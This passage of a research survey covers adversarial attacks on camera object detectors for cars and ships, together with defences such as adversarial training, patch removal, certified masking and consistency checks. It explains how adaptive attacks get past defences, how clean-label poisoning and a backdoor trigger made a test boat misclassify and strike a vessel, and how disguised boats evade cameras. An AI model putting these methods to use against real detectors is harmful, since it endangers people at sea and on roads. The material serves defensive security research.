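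## 2017 to 2026: defences that use the camera alone

Most attempts to protect detectors without adding another kind of sensor rely on adversarial training. The 2014 version trained a digit classifier on attacks that took a single step along the gradient. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues recast the idea as a contest between an attacker and an engineer, which Yan and Yin write in a form equivalent to

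$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$ that raises the loss $L$ the most for each training image $x$ with label $y$. In the outer part, the engineer chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats the same step as Chow and colleagues' hiding attack, including the projection back into the budget, but with a plus sign, so each step aims to increase the loss despite the word "descent" in the name.

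With ten attack steps per image, each weight update takes ten gradient calculations for the attack and one for the update itself, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The finished network runs at its normal speed.

### Robust detectors and their losses

In 2019 Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang proposed a training method for detectors that generates separate attacks on the class loss and the box loss. Changing a pixel can raise one loss while lowering the other. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the class loss by 0.6 and lowers the box loss by 0.5. An attack on the sum of the two losses would brighten the pixel for a net gain of 0.1, which would help the detector place the box, whereas an attack on the box loss alone would darken the pixel.

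In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the SSD detector, using PASCAL VOC photographs. They also built a version of SSD that limits how far each layer can stretch a change in its input, an approach that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested in 2013 but not tried. If no layer stretched distances, the bound for the whole network would be 1, compared with about 790,000 for AlexNet. The new detector does not quite achieve this because one pooling layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, the part that predicts boxes has no limit, and the version in the table relaxes the limits further to gain accuracy.

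The table gives mAP50. The attacks could make changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 image, shifts each colour value by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Detector | No attack | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Hiding attack | Mislabelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1% | 16.8% | 33.3% | 33.1% | 38.4% |
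| SSD with limited layers | 65.1% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| Both methods | 61.2% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 34.7% | 53.7% |

Adversarial training lowered SSD's score on clean images by 14.6 points, and the attacks still removed much of the remaining score. Another version, which kept the original method's batch normalisation (a step that rescales the outputs of each layer), scored only 46.6% on clean images, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the details of training. Training used only the attacks on the class and box losses. Adding limits on the layers made the detector slightly worse against those two attacks but better against the hiding and mislabelling attacks, which were not used in training.

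Lébé and colleagues report much better figures for KITTI, a collection of driving images. A hiding attack lowered the mAP50 of a strictly limited detector only from 76.8% to 75.9%, while it lowered that of ordinary SSD from 79.8% to 32.7%. But this attack was far fainter than the one on the PASCAL photographs. It had a Euclidean budget of 1 on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is about 0.14 of a brightness step per colour value if spread evenly. Limiting the layers roughly doubles training time but does not slow the finished detector.

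A detector's robustness also depends on how its backbone, which is usually already trained to classify images, was trained. According to *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023), using an adversarially trained backbone raised the AP50 of one detector, FCOS, by 7.5 points on attacked COCO images. RobustDet, a 2022 method, adjusts a detector's filters according to whether an image looks attacked. When Chen, Monteuuis and Petit applied it to Faster R-CNN in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), it raised mAP on attacked driving images from 0.18% to only 6.2%, and lowered mAP on clean ones from 30.2% to 19.8%. They think better tuning could improve both figures.

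The main weakness of adversarial training against patches is that it often protects against little beyond the kind of attack used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a YOLO detector on stop signs carrying adversarial patches, which cut the success rate of three stop-sign attacks from 70–85% of images to 15–19%. For patches worn by people, the success rate barely changed for one kind of patch (from 68.5% to 67.6%) and rose for another (from 58.7% to 64.6%). An attacker can also make a new patch against the retrained detector. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) studies repeated rounds of attack and retraining on YOLOv10 and finds that adversarial training alone is not enough.

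### Cleaning the image

An engineer can try to remove the attack from the image without changing the detector. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that JPEG compression, blur and added noise disrupt faint perturbations. These methods are much less effective against patches, because an attacker can change the pixels in a patch by any amount. In tests by Wu and colleagues, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of RP2 patches on stop signs only from 70.1% to 68.2%.

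Later methods therefore try to find the patch, then blur it or blank it out. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared nine of these methods using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The table shows AP50 for six of the nine when detecting people in images attacked to hide them, first as an average over all the tests and then as the worst result.

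| Defence | What it looks for | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | not given |
| LGS (2019) | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| SAC (2022) | Shapes that a network has learned to outline as patches | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi (2023) | Regions of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| PAD (2024) | Regions that do not fit the rest of the scene | 76.1% | 41.0% |
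| NAPGuard (2024) | Patches, using a detector trained to find them | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| NutNet (2024) | Regions unlike those in ordinary images | 76.5% | 55.8% |

The worst cases matter more than the good averages for a car, because an attacker could choose the patch. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. When Zheng and colleagues tested photographs of printed patches, PAD performed worse than many of the other methods because it tended to mistake people for patches.

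Many of these methods depend on training on similar patches. SAC barely helped detect people wearing the 2020 invisibility-cloak pattern, with an AP50 of 4.2%. After the researchers retrained it on a larger and more varied collection of patches, which did not include that pattern, the figure rose to 71.3%. Most of the methods also missed patches designed to look like natural pictures, but these were weaker attacks that left AP50 above 70% even with no defence.

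### Attacks that know the defence

These tests used patches made to fool the detector alone. An adaptive attack treats the detector and the cleaning step as one system and searches for a pattern that gets past both. An attacker can get past LGS, which blurs sharp changes, by adding a penalty for sharp changes to the loss. An attacker can get past SAC by using the gradients of its patch-detection network to make a pattern that the network fails to detect. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass in this way.

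An attacker who adapts to a defence usually has to accept a weaker attack. Wu and colleagues made a smooth version of a strong stop-sign pattern. Without any defence, the smooth pattern succeeded in 37.5% of images, compared with 72.8% for the original. But cleaning the images raised the smooth pattern's success rate to 41.4% with LGS and 48.3% with Jedi. LGS also lowered the detector's mAP50 on ordinary images from 56.2% to 47.2%.

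PAD and DIFFender, which uses a generative model with random steps, held up better under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through a complex or random process. But in 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned that obstructed gradients give a false sense of security. An attacker can run the cleaning step normally but compute the gradient as if the step had returned the image unchanged. If the step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. A defence that survives one adaptive attack may therefore have survived only because the attack was weak.

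### Masks and certificates

Certified defences try to end this contest with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. For classifiers, a common method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. If $p_A$ is the probability of that answer, $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up and $\sigma$ the strength of the noise, Yan and Yin give the distance within which no perturbation can change the result as

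$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $R$ is 0.32 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. That distance is Euclidean, so a patch that changed a single colour value from 0.2 to 0.6 would already exceed it. Patches need a different kind of proof, one that limits the area an attacker can change and not the strength of the change.

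*DetectorGuard* (2021) offers such a proof against hiding attacks. For an object that passes its analysis, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert, whatever pattern the attacker uses and wherever the threat model allows the patch to be. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. An alert does not give the object's location, and the car still needs a safe way to respond to it.

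*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, 2022) aims to recover the object itself. The method masks part of the image, runs an ordinary detector on what remains, and repeats this with many different masks. If a stop sign lies between pixel columns 300 and 395 and an adversarial patch between columns 410 and 470, blacking out everything to the right of column 400 removes the whole patch and leaves the sign visible. If the detector finds the sign in the remaining image, it will do so whatever pattern the patch shows.

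The patch's location is unknown, so the defence draws many vertical and horizontal lines across the image and makes two masked copies for each line, one with each side covered. It then adds the boxes found in the masked copies to those from the full image, leaving out boxes that largely repeat one already there. The analysis certifies an object only if, for every position the patch could take, at least one masked copy covers the whole patch and still lets the detector find the object.

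A patch in the middle of the sign is much harder to defend against. Any line that separates the whole patch from the rest of the image also cuts through the sign, so the detector has to recognise the sign from a fragment. In digital tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker reduced the success rate of RP2 patches on stop signs only from 70.1% to 60.2%, and it gave no protection against patches on cars. These results are consistent with the proof, which covers only certified objects. Wu and colleagues also counted a badly placed box as a success for the attacker.

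The guarantee applies only to the number and size of patches the engineer assumed in advance, so it does not cover a larger patch or an extra one. It also does not cover every object. Xiang reports certifying a share of objects about 10 to 40 percentage points higher than in earlier work, or 2 to 6 times as large. Together these ranges imply certified shares between 12% and 80%, depending on the setting, so at least a fifth of objects had no guarantee even in the best case. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about 1%.

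Zheng and colleagues found that certified defences did worse than the best cleaning methods against an actual attack. Against one patch made by the T-SEA method, YOLOv3's AP50 for people was 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 68.5% with DetectorGuard, both certified defences, compared with 87.4% with NutNet, a cleaning method. However, NutNet offers no guarantee against other attacks.

ObjectSeeker's slowness is a more serious obstacle to using it in a car. Wu and colleagues found that it takes 96.6 times as long to run as the detector alone. On the small onboard computer they used for other speed tests, the detector alone processed 66.9 frames per second. ObjectSeeker would therefore need about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres.

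### Comparing one output with another

Consistency checks are meant to detect an attack under way. Many adversarial examples are fragile, so an unimportant change to the image can produce a very different output. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, ran YOLOv3 on each video frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, then measured how far the two sets of boxes differed. They gave small boxes less weight because small objects come and go even in ordinary images. They also required the disagreement to last for several frames, because a tracker ignores shorter errors. Their measure was more accurate than one based on mAP in 27 of 30 experiments. Those experiments used altered image files. A printed pattern has to survive changes in colour and lighting to work, so it would probably also survive the loss of a few colour levels.

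A system can also check whether an object fits its context. A stop sign in the middle of a motorway lane or a pedestrian lying flat on the asphalt should raise suspicion. Wu and colleagues suggest using such checks against false objects, which their own defence does not address. Context helps less against attacks that hide objects, because an empty stretch of road looks normal.

Chen and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, compared two tasks run on the same image in a study from August 2026. One model draws boxes around objects, and the other performs instance segmentation, which means tracing each object's outline. An object counts as consistent if the two models give it the same label and their boxes have an IoU above a set value, such as 0.5. If $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ are the numbers of objects that the models report and $M$ the number of matches, the consistency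 score is

$$C=\frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}$$

A score below a threshold triggers an alarm. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to one of the two models and used 40 steps of PGD to change pixel values in 1,000 driving images by up to 16 out of 255. The researchers report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked image scores lower than a random clean one. It exceeded 85% for all 30 pairs of models and reached 99.9% for the best. The best pairs had similar designs. Attacks transferred easily between these models but made them report different false objects.

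An adaptive attacker can try to fool both the detector and the segmentation model and make their errors agree. For one pair of models, such an attack cut the detector's mAP from 29.8% to 1.2% and the segmentation model's from 19.8% to 2.7%. The consistency score was 0.52 under this attack, 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector, and 0.91 for clean images. The lowest AUC reported under the adaptive attack was still 0.95, but even an AUC this high can allow frequent false alarms. The system runs at 20 frames per second, so a threshold that flags 5% of clean frames would cause one false alarm per second on average.

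The score is also better at detecting attacks that wreck the whole output than attacks that hide one object. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and a patch hides one from the detector only. Nine matches remain among nine boxes and ten outlines, which gives a score of 0.95. This is higher than the average for clean images, so no sensible threshold would catch the attack. If the patch hides the object from both models, the score is a perfect 1.

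Chen and colleagues' defence raised an alarm for a printed stop sign that fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, because the segmentation model still recognised it. The sign's pattern had been optimised only to fool the detector. The test car logged the alarm without acting on it, and an alarm does not restore the sign the detector missed.

### Detectors made from random numbers

AdROD, the defence by Wu and colleagues, tries to keep the attacker from knowing which detector will process the image. It uses a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Fed with random numbers, the hypernetwork produces a new set of detectors for each frame. Generating every weight of a small YOLO model would take a hypernetwork of 635 million parameters, so AdROD generates only a correction to the existing weights $\Theta$:

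$$\Theta'=\Theta+BA$$

If a layer has 512 by 512 weights, $B$ is 512 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 512, so the hypernetwork produces 4,096 numbers instead of 262,144. This reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

Varying only the weights was a weak defence, as the twelve-network ensemble had been in 2014. A stop-sign attack succeeded in 61.3% of images against ten detectors that differed only in their weights, compared with 70.5% without that variation. AdROD therefore also shuffles the pixels inside each 4-by-4 block, in an order set by the same random numbers, and trains each detector on images shuffled in its own order. With both measures, the attack's success rate fell to 19.5%.

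AdROD uses disagreement among the ten detectors to choose which doubtful boxes to keep, because keeping every box that any of them reports would add many false ones. A patch rarely suppresses all ten detectors equally, so their objectness scores for an attacked object vary widely, while ordinary false detections get more uniform scores. AdROD keeps the confident boxes and the few doubtful ones whose scores vary most, then merges them with the original detector's output. This brought mAP50 on ordinary images back to 54.1%, close to the undefended detector's 56.2%.

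Researchers usually assume that an adaptive attacker knows everything about a defence, but Wu and colleagues withheld the random numbers drawn during the drive. This attacker can use the hypernetwork to generate sample detectors and look for a pattern that fools them all. The best such attack succeeded in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for an attacker who knew only the original detector. Adding a term to make the detectors agree with one another did not help the attacker.

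The 25.7% came from an attack on two sample detectors at a time. With ten, the attack's success rate fell to 15.3%, and the pattern's success against the undefended detector also fell, from 62.1% to 22.2%. More samples should give the attacker more information about the defence, so the search probably failed to find a strong pattern. A longer or better-designed search might succeed more often.

Running ten detectors on every frame takes 13 times as long as running one, which slowed an onboard computer to 5.4 frames per second. A second mode, AdROD-II, normally runs only the original detector and a tracker, at 68.7 frames per second. Objects that drive away shrink before they disappear, and objects that pass behind something disappear gradually. If a tracked object instead disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, AdROD-II starts generating detectors and stops as soon as one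 of them finds the object again. Under attack, it averaged 13.9 frames per second. It cannot help with objects that the original detector never found.

On a private road, a printed pattern hid a stop sign from the ordinary detector in every frame when the car was between 8 and 4 metres away. Over the whole approach, starting at 20 metres, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the continuous mode and 5.8% with AdROD-II. In recordings from an independently organised vehicle security challenge, with a different camera and a car moving at 20 km/h, one version of the pattern succeeded in 31.0% and 34.5% of frames with the defences, compared with 75.9% without them.

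Wu and colleagues also simulated complete approaches to an attacked sign. Neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the continuous mode missed none, but AdROD-II occasionally missed one because it had fewer frames in which to start tracking the sign. AdROD-II missed more stops at 40 km/h when the researchers lowered the processing rate to between 5 and 10 images per second.

### Every check reads the same pixels

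All these defences rely on the image the attacker has altered. A second model can expose an attack only if the pattern affects the two models differently, and an attacker who knows about both can design a pattern to fool both. Random weights and shuffled pixels make this harder, but the attacker can still look for a pattern that works on most of the detectors the system is likely to generate.

This limit affects certification less than the other methods, because at least one masked image contains none of the attacker's pixels. For a certified object, the result does not depend on how well the pattern is designed. But the mask has to leave enough of the object for the detector to recognise. Masking a patch on a bus shelter leaves a nearby stop sign visible, and masking a pattern on a T-shirt leaves the wearer's head and legs. A mask that covered all of the full-body camouflage that Lyu and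 colleagues stuck to an Audi would also cover almost the whole car.

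## 2020 to 2026: attacks on detectors at sea

A ship's camera has to detect other vessels from much further away than a car's camera has to detect a stop sign. In a camera image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees, a stop sign 75 centimetres across is about 25 pixels wide at 50 metres. With the same camera, a 10-metre yacht seen side-on from one nautical mile (1,852 metres) is 9 pixels wide, and a 2-metre patch on its hull covers less than 2 pixels, too few to show any pattern. The patch is 30 pixels wide only at about 110 metres, a distance that a boat doing 15 knots (28 km/h) covers in 14 seconds.

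### What changes on the water

This geometry should make it harder to hide a vessel with a patch. A large ship has to start turning or slowing while the other vessel is still far away, and at that range the patch looks blurred on camera. A ship's camera also has more time to detect the other vessel. Two vessels approaching head-on at 10 knots each take six minutes to close from two nautical miles, which is 10,800 frames at 30 frames per second. A car approaching a stop sign from 50 metres at 50 km/h has 108. But a small, distant object tends to get a low confidence score anyway, so an attacker may not have to lower it much, and a hull has room for a far larger pattern than a road sign does. All of this is inference, since no study described here reports success rates at different distances at sea.

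Bad viewing conditions weaken detectors, which leaves an attacker less to do. In *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added 25 kinds of synthetic disturbance to three collections of images taken on the water, including sun glare off the water, droplets on the lens and mixtures such as fog with rain. Changes in contrast cut the mAP50 of the smallest YOLOv8 model by 43.0% on one collection, and contrast changes combined with raindrops cut it by 59.5%. Larger models lost less.

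Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, combined patches with simulated weather in photographs of boats. Severe glare or spray added up to 22 percentage points to the share of boats that a patch hid, excluding boats that the weather alone had hidden. A simulated rough sea made little difference. A rolling deck moves every vessel around the image, so a patch has to work in many positions, but an attacker can prepare for that by averaging over many views when designing it.

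Training images for maritime detectors are scarce. A widely used collection, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, consists of 51 video clips. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Evaluating the Vulnerability of YOLOv5 to Adversarial Attacks for Enhanced Cybersecurity*, used a corrected version, SMD-Plus, with 125,872 labelled ships but only 3,798 kayaks, 3,657 buoys and 1,926 sailing boats. Many of these labels presumably mark the same object in successive frames. In the same researchers' *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* (2023), a detector found 94.1% of the ships and 46.7% of the kayaks, but it also found every sailing boat, so scarcity does not fully explain the difference. The shortage probably helps attackers, because a surrogate trained on one of the few public collections is likely to share training data with the target. On MNIST, shared training data helped attacks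 transfer more than a shared design did, but none of these studies measured that effect for ships.

A car can compare its detections with lanes, kerbs and a map of known signs. Charts show buoys and lighthouses, but a vessel can appear almost anywhere on open water, so a context check has little basis for rejecting a false one. Some production cars also protect road-sign detection by storing the signs' locations, which would not work for a moving boat. These differences suggest that appearing attacks should be easier to sustain at sea, but no measurements confirm this.

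### Altered and poisoned ship images

In their first study, Lee and Lee trained a small YOLOv5 model on ordinary SMD-Plus images, then altered the test images and measured how far the model's accuracy fell from 89.6%. This is a test-time attack, but the paper describes adversarial attacks as tampering with training data, and in its scenario a developer unknowingly trains a detector on altered images.

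They computed the changes on six image classifiers, using four gradient methods and five budgets, which gave 120 altered test sets. They did not use the detector to compute the changes, so the results measure transfer from classifiers to a detector. The table shows the detector's accuracy for two of the six classifiers. The budget $\epsilon$ is on a colour scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps and 0.3 is about 76.

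| Attack | Surrogate | $\epsilon=0.01$ | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | AlexNet | 87.3% | 61.2% | 13.2% |
| Fast gradient sign | Inception v3 | 82.7% | 35.5% | 1.1% |
| Iterative | AlexNet | 86.1% | 74.0% | 67.1% |
| Iterative | Inception v3 | 83.2% | 64.9% | 60.1% |
| PGD | AlexNet | 83.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| PGD | Inception v3 | 81.9% | 60.8% | 58.7% |

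The faintest changes lowered the detector's score by 2 to 9 percentage points across all six classifiers. The single-step method did the most damage at large budgets, as it often does in transfer attacks, but the comparison is not quite fair because the iterative method, with 20 steps of 0.01 each, could not change a colour value by more than 0.2. That cap probably explains why a budget of 0.3 added so little. Lee and Lee also did not test random noise of the same size. A change of 76 brightness steps in every pixel would harm most detectors whatever its direction, so the lowest scores are weak evidence that the adversarial design mattered. They judged changes of up to 0.1 hard to tell from optical noise, but did not test this with viewers.

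Their second study does concern training data. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker leaves every label correct. Suppose a pirate wants a collision-avoidance system to mistake an approaching boat for a ferry. The attacker takes a picture of a ferry and alters it faintly until its features inside the network resemble those of the pirate's boat. A developer who finds the picture online sees a ferry labelled "ferry" and accepts it. Training then teaches the network to associate the boat's features with the label "ferry", and the finished model makes that mistake when the real boat arrives. (The steps that Lee and Lee list start from a picture of a boat and film of a ferry, which by this mechanism would produce the opposite error.)

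The fault is in the model's weights. The pirate's boat is not an adversarial example, because it carries no pattern and nobody has altered the camera's image of it. A defence that cleans images or searches for patches would therefore have nothing to remove or detect. Developers would have to check where their training images came from, which is harder when they have few images to choose from.

The study gives results for two video clips. The model misclassified all 168 frames of one and none of the 528 frames of the other, though it missed the object in two of those 528. That pattern would fit a poison made for one scene, which would barely affect the model's ordinary test results. The pirate would then have to reproduce the filmed approach closely, and two clips are too few to determine how closely.

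### Two uncrewed boats at Plymouth

Researchers at the University of Plymouth have tested attacks on boats. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023) sets out a procedure called RED-AI for red teaming, in which a team plays the attacker to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. In its five stages, the team agrees the scope and rules with the system's owner; gathers information and works out likely threats; tries the attacks and ranks them by ease and consequence; reports the results with suggested remedies; and retests after the owner makes changes.

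They applied it to *Bauza*, an experimental uncrewed Royal Navy vessel that the university operates. A person normally controls *Bauza* by satellite link. If the link fails, a YOLOv8 detector fed by the front camera takes over. The boat continues its mission if the detector detects nothing and stops if it detects any object. A hiding attack would therefore keep the boat moving towards an object the detector had missed, while an appearing attack would stop it until the link returned. For the riskier tests, the researchers put the same software on a much smaller boat, *Yellow Tin*, and kept manual control of the throttle. They worked in Plymouth Sound, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory.

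The detector had no defences against adversarial attacks and no second kind of sensor to check it. The attack that worked on the water was a backdoor. The researchers used a USB device that imitated a keyboard to run a program on a development computer. The program added a multicoloured pattern to training images and changed their labels. The model trained on these images detected vessels normally until someone displayed the pattern on one. It then misclassified that vessel, and the uncrewed boat ran into it.

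This was also a poisoning attack, but its trigger was a physical object in front of a real camera. It worked from a considerable distance. Bright patterns worked from further away than marine camouflage, and sheets of 2 by 1 metres worked from further away than A4 paper. The position of the sun changed the result, and salt or water droplets on the camera housing weakened both the attack and ordinary detection. Reifschneider's simulated spray made hull patches more effective, probably because those patches were meant to hide the ship, and anything that lowers the detection score helps with that. A backdoor needs the detector to recognise its trigger, which is harder through a dirty lens.

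Walter and colleagues tried their test-time attacks only on image files. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes, keeps the most successful and repeats, so it needs no gradients. Small changes across a whole image lowered the detector's confidence in one boat from 0.82 to below the threshold of 0.3. Changing a single pixel, which earlier researchers had reported as effective on small images, worked less well on the high-resolution camera images. Changing 50 pixels had limited success. A patch pasted onto a vessel's wheelhouse hid the vessel completely, but rain, waves and poor light had already reduced its score to 0.57.

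The researchers consider a printed patch one of the most likely attacks on such a boat because it needs no access to the onboard computer. An attacker would need that access to alter the video feed, and with it could more simply take control of the boat. The researchers' judgement is reasonable, but the framework study includes no physical test of a patch made to fool an untampered model.

The Plymouth group has repeatedly stressed that attacks behave differently at sea than in the laboratory. The observations about sun, salt and pattern size support this, but the framework study doesn't report success rates or the number of runs, so readers can't tell from it how large the difference is. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes further sea tests of attacks, together with a defence that combines several sensors,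 and again reports notable differences between laboratory and sea.

### Ships seen from above

A separate line of research studies attacks on detectors that find ships in satellite or aerial images. These images show ships from above, and the detectors are used for traffic monitoring, fisheries control, or search and rescue. A patch that fools such a detector does not show that another ship's collision-avoidance camera would miss the hull.

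In *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) used HRSC2016, a collection of 1,061 overhead images with 2,976 ships. Their loss resembles the one Thys and colleagues used to hide people. During training, they varied brightness, blur and simulated rain only within the area of each ship, because varying the whole image can create false detections in the background that interfere with the search for a good patch.

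| Detector | Random patch | Patch trained without variation | Whole image varied | Only ships varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-M | 7.1% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| YOLOv5-S | 10.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| YOLOv5-N | 7.6% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

The figures are attack success rates. The random patches show that covering part of a ship explains only a small share of the effect. The new training method clearly helped against the largest of the three models but made almost no difference against the other two. Patches trained on one model succeeded against the others about 31% to 50% of the time, but this is an easy test of transfer because all three models are different sizes of the same YOLO version.

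Liu and colleagues tested their attack only on image files. They suggest that their success rates are lower than those for everyday photographs because a ship is large and the patch covers little of it. Their size setting was 0.12, which for a ship 100 metres long and 15 metres wide means a patch 12 to 13 metres across, whether the setting refers to the ship's length or its area. To use the attack at sea, someone would have to print a patch that size and lay it on a working deck.

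### A disguised boat and its speed

Reifschneider's study covers a third viewpoint, that of a shore camera used to protect a port from uncrewed boats carrying explosives. He trained three detectors, two sizes of YOLO11 and the transformer detector RT-DETR, on 25,262 images, of which only 261 showed such boats. The detectors found 91% to 96% of the undisguised boats in the test images. He then pasted smooth, printable patches onto the hulls. When the attacker knew the detector, the patches hid 6 of 33 boats (18%) from one YOLO11 model and 8 of 35 (23%) from the other. Patches made for one size of YOLO11 hid 18% to 29% of boats from the other size, but only 5% to 8% from RT-DETR.

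In Reifschneider's tests, none of 420 attempts made a detector label a hostile boat as a fishing or recreational boat. He notes that earlier researchers had made detectors label cars as buses in over 90% of trials, and that his small targets and scarce training images might explain the difference. He used only a few dozen images per test and one method of making patches, so his result does not rule out that such attacks could work at sea.

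A boat that the camera's detector misses still leaves a radar track, and a track with no matching detection can raise an alarm. A hostile boat built or dressed to look like a fishing boat passes that check, because the camera does detect it. Reifschneider therefore proposes using radar to check whether a vessel moves as its apparent class normally does. A disguised boat would then have to move like the boat it imitates to avoid suspicion. PercepGuard, a 2023 method for cars, had already compared class with motion, but it measured motion from the same camera, so one attack could corrupt both.

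The system applies two limits. One is on speed, and the other is on closing rate, the speed at which the vessel approaches the protected site. A vessel travelling at speed $v$ at an angle $\theta$ to the direct line has a closing rate of

$$v_c = v\cos\theta$$

For recreational boats, the limits are 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. A boat travelling at 20 knots exceeds the closing-rate limit if it heads straight for the port, but neither limit if it is passing by. Reifschneider set the limits using AIS data from United States waters for one week in June 2023. He created attacks by taking a harmless vessel's recorded approach and replacing the last part with a simulated run towards the site. He assumed that the camera had already accepted the disguise, so he tested only the motion check.

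The table covers boats labelled recreational that turned to attack within four nautical miles. The last two rows give the share of real, harmless approaches that raised an alarm.

| Straight run at | Speed limit | Closing-rate limit | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 11.4% | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| 15 knots | 11.5% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| 20 knots | 11.5% | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| 30.3 knots | 96.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
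| False alarms, all vessels | 2.8% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| False alarms, recreational | not given | 10.4% | 12.3% |

The combined column is sometimes slightly lower because it includes a replay that the closing-rate check could not score. The alarms behind the 27.2% at 10 knots came from the recorded, harmless part of the track and were not real detections, because a boat at 10 knots stays below both limits. At a port where 100 recreational boats come close in a day, a false-alarm rate of 12.3% would mean about 12 false alarms a day. Recreational boats are also the most plausible disguise for a fast attacker.

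The check fails when a boat keeps its closing rate low by approaching at an angle and stays under the speed limit. The two limits together flagged 27% of one set of such replays. A boat that stays below the closing-rate limit needs at least 31 minutes to arrive from six nautical miles, which gives patrols and lookouts longer to notice it. If it turns towards the site at the last mile, the system usually raises an alarm, but the median warning is half a minute.

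Most of the protection comes from measuring how fast something approaches, and the camera's label adds little to the main result. When Reifschneider applied one closing-rate limit to every class, the system still flagged 91.3% of straight runs at 15 knots and 90.3% at 20 knots. The label mattered much more for boats disguised as sailing boats. Without it, detection fell from nine of nine replays to none, but those nine came from only five recorded trips.

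The system could perform worse in practice because the study used AIS positions in place of radar, which is noisier and can lose a track. The study also assumed that the system always matched each radar track to the right boat in the image, but it may make mistakes in a crowded harbour. AIS data also leave out small boats without a transponder, whose ordinary movements would affect the false-alarm rate.

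### How much has been tested at sea

The attack experiments come from four groups. Only the Plymouth group reports tests on the water; the Korean, overhead and shore-camera studies were entirely digital. Plymouth's framework study used two boats running the same detector, in waters off England and Portugal. Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025), in *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology*, extended the group's security tests to remote operating centres. No independent team has repeated the attacks on other vessels. Researchers working on cars have made printed signs, clothing, posters and a full-size camouflaged Audi, and often report counts of frames or drives. None of these maritime studies gives a success rate for a printed adversarial pattern filmed from a moving vessel.

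The digital results show that ship detectors have the same basic weakness as other detectors, which is unsurprising because they are mostly the same YOLO models trained on different images. But digital tests cannot establish how often a patch would still work despite distance, spray and a moving deck, or whether it would make a ship change course.

None of these studies documents hostile use of an adversarial pattern at sea, and Lee and Lee wrote in 2023 that the maritime industry had not yet experienced such attacks. However, Reifschneider cites confirmed attacks on merchant ships in the Red Sea in which Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage, and reports of explosive boats carrying dummies to look crewed. These physical disguises require no knowledge of any detector, and they can deceive a human lookout as well as a camera system.

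## 2020 to 2026: what a second kind of sensor prevents

A patch on a hull changes the camera image but not the radar echo. Many engineers therefore regard sensor fusion as a general defence against adversarial examples. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) reason in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that if an attacker leaves at least one kind of sensor unaffected, a fusion method could in principle always use that sensor to detect or prevent the attack.

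A given car or ship might not combine its camera data with radar or lidar data. Where it does, this fusion protects it only if the attack leaves the radar or lidar data unchanged, the system detects that its sensors disagree, and it then uses the correct data. For each of these conditions, researchers have found cases in which it fails.

### When two sensors disagree

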